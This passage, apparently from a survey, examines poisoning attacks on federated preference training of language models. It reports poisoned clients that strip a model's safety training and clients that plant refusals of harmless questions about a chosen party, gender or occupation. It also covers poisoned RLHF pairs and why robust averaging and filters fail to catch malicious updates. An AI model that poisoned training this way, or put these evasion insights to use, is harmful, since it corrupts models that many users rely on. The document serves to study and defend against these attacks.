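| Defence | Ye and colleagues, Llama2-7B | Tao and colleagues, Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoned clients | 66.2 | 75.8 |
| None (FedAvg) | 26.0 | 14.8 |
| Median | 23.9 | |
| Trimmed mean | 26.4 | 11.4 |
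| Krum or Multi-Krum | 27.9 | 20.6 |
| Filter trained on known attacks | | 77.1 |
| Safety training after the last round | 84.2 | |

For each weight, the median takes the middle value across the clients' updates, while the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbors, and Multi-Krum keeps several.

They fail partly because the rounds are small. If three of ten clients are poisoned and the server draws three clients per round, at least two of the three are poisoned in 22 of the 120 possible draws, or 18%. In those rounds the attackers are the majority and can control the median. Larger rounds would make this rare.

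Ye and colleagues give a different explanation. Training on harmful requests and training on ordinary ones both teach the model to answer directly and in detail, so the clients' updates look alike. In a separate test with four poisoned clients out of ten, the updates did not cluster by similarity, and Krum gave two honest clients a weight of zero.

The older defences did slightly better than that study's abstract suggests. The abstract puts their improvement at 4 points at most, but one of the study's tables shows that a method called DnC raised a simpler safety score, which looks for refusal phrases, from 30.6% to 45.6%. The score was 79.0% without an attack, so most of the damage remained.

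### A model that refuses chosen topics

Poisoned clients can also make a model refuse harmless questions. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) tested this with Llama2-7B in simulations where the clients took part in all 30 rounds. The targets were questions about one political party, one gender or one of two occupations. When 10% of the clients were poisoned, the model refused 59% of the targeted questions on average, and 66% when those clients also altered how they trained. With two poisoned clients out of ten, it refused at least 95% of the questions about the party, while its helpfulness and safety scores stayed close to normal.

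The researchers tried four defences in the setting with two poisoned clients. Two used robust averaging and two looked for unusual updates. The refusal rate stayed between 91% and 97%. They attribute this to how little a model has to change to refuse. It can already refuse and only needs to begin its answer with an apology, whereas a new kind of answer changes the whole text. In their measurements, the poisoned updates were closer to the previous round's model than the honest ones were, so a defence that removes outliers would have removed honest clients.

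Al Mamun and colleagues also write that existing defences stop attacks that make a model answer harmful requests, which contradicts the other two studies. Their honest clients trained partly on safety examples, which directly oppose such an attack. All ten clients also took part in every round, so the two attackers were never a majority. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

For preference training, this kind of bias may be a greater danger than lost safety. A selector that learns to prefer evasive replies on one topic would pass that preference on to the language model, while the selector's accuracy on other topics would look normal.

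### Poisoned pairs in central training

Studies of central training examine attacks on preference data more directly. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) reports that when poisoned pairs were added to the data for ordinary RLHF, the finished language model mentioned names the attacker chose, in the tone the attacker wanted. It also reports that a reward model with 3 billion weights was vulnerable. The paper recommends that companies keep the reward model's data separate from the examples used in the first phase of fine-tuning. A company that collects preferences through federated training and writes its own fine-tuning examples would already do this.

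Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) propose a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. It removes the pairs whose two replies differ most, because flipping their labels could do the most harm. To test it, they trained a simple DPO policy with fixed text features on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences data, with 30% of the labels flipped. They measured how far the result was from a policy trained on the true labels, with 0 meaning identical behaviour.

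When the attacker flipped exactly those pairs, the distance was 0.155 for ordinary DPO and 0.018 with the defence. This is the best case for the defence, because it removed the same 48,000 pairs that the attacker flipped. The remaining 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data. Against an attacker who aimed for a particular policy, the defence lowered the distance only from 0.130 to 0.118. Both runs also used a penalty that kept the policy near its starting point. When the attacker flipped fewer than 20% of the labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack.

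A federated server cannot use this method because it doesn't hold the reply pairs. A phone could apply it to its own pairs, since the calculation needs only the two replies and not which one the user chose. But a malicious client would have no reason to do so.

### A filter for known attacks

The filter from *Safe-FedLLM* is the only defence in the table that restored safety during the training rounds. It is a logistic regression that estimates the probability that a client is malicious from changes to the B matrices of the client's adapter in the first layer of the language model. Tao and colleagues trained it beforehand on labeled updates from simulated honest and poisoned clients.

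The server turns the result into a trust factor wᵢ between 0 and 1, and multiplies each client's weight in FedAvg by it:

$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{n_i w_i}{\sum_j n_j w_j},$$

where nᵢ is the client's number of examples. With three equal clients and factors of 1, 1 and 0.02, the third client gets 1% of the weight. If all three had a factor of 0.02, each would get a third, as if nothing were wrong. The server therefore skips the round when the average factor is below 0.2.

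The filter found differences where Ye and colleagues saw none, probably because it learned from labeled examples, while they had only compared clients with one another. Its training data and the simulated attackers' data were different examples from the same datasets, so the results do not show how it would handle an unfamiliar attack. Tao and colleagues add that the filter has to be retrained for each language model and assumes that clients start their adapters from the same random seed.

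The filter also becomes less accurate as the shared model changes, so two of its three versions fix each client's trust factor after 20 rounds and cannot react to later behavior. In the third, every client trains an extra adapter, used only by the filter, that always starts from the same point. This version gave the best results on average, but it doubled GPU memory use from 20.6 to 41.2 GB in the researchers' tests, which would be hard to provide on a phone. The server also has to trust each client to train both adapters on the same data.

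A version for preferences would need labeled examples of poisoned preference updates. Nobody could label them without first deciding which preferences are illegitimate.

### Repair after the last round

The server can also correct the model after federated training ends. Ye and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 examples, a mix of ordinary questions with helpful answers and harmful requests with safe answers, and trained the attacked model on them for 500 steps. The share of safe answers rose from 26.0% to 84.2%, higher than without an attack, and helpfulness did not drop. The method worked about as well with 50 and 100 clients. The share of safe answers was only 44.2% when the server used examples from an existing dataset, and 72.9% when the attacked model wrote its own.

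This works because the company can write down what a safe answer looks like. It cannot do the same for taste, since no set of examples shows how much humor users want. The company would also have to know which topics the attack targets. In Al Mamun and colleagues' central tests, a model still refused 19% to 27% of the questions on its targeted topics after 150 passes over 1,000 unrelated examples.

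Repair still suits federated preference training in one respect, because a company that uses a selector trains its language model centrally afterwards and can mix its own safety pairs into that step without the clients' help.

### A rare taste looks like an attack

Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) argue for distributed training on preferences in *Vision Paper*. They point out that robust averaging assumes honest clients send similar updates. In their example, a community that truly distrusts medical institutions could send the same update as an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. They write that no existing method handles this, and their own experiments include no attackers.

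In the humor example, suppose nine clients send +1 and the tenth, an honest user who dislikes jokes, sends −1. The attacker's update of −19 also becomes −1 after capping. The average is +0.8 in both cases, but the median and the trimmed mean are +1, so robust averaging removes all of the honest user's influence as well as the attacker's.

Taking the median can also remove the influence of a large minority. With 21 clients at +1 and 19 at −1, the average is +0.05 and the median is +1. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, the shared model was a good starting point for everyone because opposite tastes canceled out. A median would stop them from canceling, though nobody seems to have tested this.

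The theory of robust averaging makes the same link between disagreement and risk. Let x̄_H be the mean update of the honest clients H, and F the result that the server computes from all updates. A rule counts as robust if

$$\|F-\bar{x}_H\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|x_i-\bar{x}_H\|^2.$$

The right side is κ times the variance of the honest updates, so an attacker can cause a larger error when honest users disagree more. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026), κ typically grows with the share of malicious clients. If all honest clients send +1, the variance is zero and the server recovers +1 exactly. If half send +1 and half send −1, the variance is 1, and with κ = 0.1 the result may be off by up to 0.32.

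One answer is to reduce the disagreement between updates before combining them. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing such defenses, offers a step called nearest-neighbor mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the updates closest to it. Suppose six honest clients send +1, three honest clients send −1, and an attacker sends −19. The honest mean is 0.33, but the plain median is +1. If the server expects one attacker, it averages each update with its eight nearest neighbors. This moves all nine honest updates to 0.33 and the attacker's to −1.89, so the median becomes 0.33 and reflects the minority's updates as well.

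The result depends on how many attackers the server expects. If it allows for four, it averages groups of six. The clients at +1 then average only with one another, and the median returns to +1. Honest minorities therefore lose their influence when the server protects against more attackers.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* has clients share the part of the model that detects features, while each keeps its own final layer. Honest clients should agree more about how to recognize a joke than about whether they like jokes, so it should be harder for an attacker to pass off a malicious update as ordinary disagreement. pFedDPO and FedPDPO divide their models in a similar way, but for personalization rather than security.

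Jiang and colleagues suggest two further checks. The server could compare each update with those of a few trusted clients, or test whether an update changes the ranking of answers to prompts where the safe answer is known. They concede that neither solves the problem. The first would make the trusted clients' preferences the standard for everyone, and the second catches only attacks on known safety questions. They also argue that distributed training degrades gracefully because a malicious client can influence only its own contribution, but a fall from 75.8% to 20.8% with two malicious clients in ten does not fit that claim.

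### Screening what the server cannot see

With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates, but a median or a filter needs each individual update. The table compares the defences on both problems, based on how each one works rather than on tests.

| Defence | Effect on an honest user with rare tastes | Possible when the server sees only a sum? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on update size | Same influence as anyone else | Yes, if each phone caps its own update |
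| Median or trimmed mean | Little or no influence | No |
| Krum | May exclude the user | No |
| Trained filter | Depends on whether the taste resembles a known attack | No |
| Later safety training | Keeps any influence that does not conflict with the safety examples | Yes |

Capping treats unusual users most fairly, but under secure aggregation the phone has to apply the cap, and a modified app can skip it. The phone could attach a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server check that a number is within a limit without seeing the number, but this takes extra computation on every phone.

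Summing updates in small groups is a compromise between privacy and protection from malicious clients. If the server splits 50 clients into ten groups of five and sees one sum per group, two attackers can corrupt at most two sums, and taking the median of the ten limits their effect. But each client's update is mixed with only four others. A program in secure hardware could instead inspect every update and release only the combined result.

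### When groups count equally

Methods that protect minorities can also strengthen attackers. If four of 40 clients are poisoned and all 40 have equal numbers of pairs, FedAvg gives the attackers 10% of the weight. If the server instead sorts clients into five groups and weights the groups equally, as FedGD does, four attackers who form one group get 20%. With honest updates of +1 and poisoned updates capped at −1, the average update falls from 0.8 to 0.6. A single attacker alone in a group would also get 20%, eight times its share under FedAvg.

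Attackers with the same false labels are likely to end up in the same group, because the server groups clients whose choices fit the same model. FedBiscuit is less exposed to this because it makes the groups equal in size. The four attackers would share a group with four honest clients, and the other groups' selectors could outvote that group's selector.

The server could weight groups by the square root of their size. With four honest groups of nine clients and one group of four attackers, the weights would be 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2, so the attackers would hold 14% of the total weight. A small honest group would lose the same amount of protection, since the server cannot distinguish it from a small group of attackers.

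Mixture-of-Rewards is vulnerable in another way because its router sends each response to only one client, and the server uses that client's score as the reward. The server doesn't average scores from several clients, so a false score isn't diluted.

### Users who exaggerate

Some users may bend the shared model toward their own taste without wanting to damage it. In the four-user example, three users have a taste of +2 for humor and one has −2, so the average is +1. If the fourth user reported −6, the average would be 0, and if they reported −14, it would be −2, which is their own taste. Users can exaggerate like this without modifying the app. The fourth user would normally still pick the funny reply 12% of the time, and if they never pick it, the model trained on their phone will show a stronger dislike than they have. They can also answer more comparisons, since FedAvg gives more weight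 to clients with more pairs.

Exaggerating can backfire if other users do it too. Suppose the server limits each user's reported taste to between −3 and +3. If only the fourth user exaggerates, reporting −3 instead of −2, the average falls from 1 to 0.75. If the other three respond by reporting +3, the average rises to 1.5, and the fourth user is worse off than if everyone had been honest.

Rules that favor badly served groups also give clients a reason to make false reports. In Srewa and colleagues' adaptive rule, a group's weight rises as its recorded score falls. Two groups that both have a record of 0.8 get 50% each. If one of them reports scores that are 0.2 too low, its record drifts down to 0.6 and it gets more weight than the other. APPA's version of the rule would respond to this gap as if it were real. FedGD's balanced sampling gives clients a similar reason to lie about which group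 they belong to. With groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5, a client that claims to belong to a small group takes part three times as often as one in a large group.

The server can combine reports in a way that gives users no reason to lie, but the methods for doing so have drawbacks. With a median, the fourth user gains nothing by exaggerating, because the result is +2 whether they report −2 or −20. But reporting honestly doesn't help them either, and the model ends up further from their taste than with an average. The median also removes the incentive to lie only for a single number, or for several that users care about independently, whereas the weights of a neural network affect the output together. The server could instead pick one user at random and adopt that user's taste. The fourth user would have a one-in-four chance of being picked, but the model would learn from only one person's thirty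 pairs.

Another remedy, from economics, is to charge users for the loss that their answers cause others. Suppose each user's loss is the squared distance between the shared weight and their taste. Without the fourth user, the weight would be +2 and the other three would lose nothing. With the fourth user, it is +1 and they lose 1 each, so the fourth user pays 3. A user with a taste of +2 pays only 0.33, because removing that user would reduce the others' total loss from 11 to 10.67. Under these charges no one can gain by lying, but the user with the unusual taste pays nine times as much as each of the others. To calculate the charges, the server would also have to retrain the model without each user in turn, and would need to know who sent what.

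Personalization removes much of the motive for users to manipulate the shared model. If each phone further trains that model on its own user's preference pairs, a user who wants plain replies can get them without changing what anyone else gets. Personalization does not discourage an advertiser or political group that wants to change other people's models, and the users with the fewest pairs of their own would be the least able to train such a change away.
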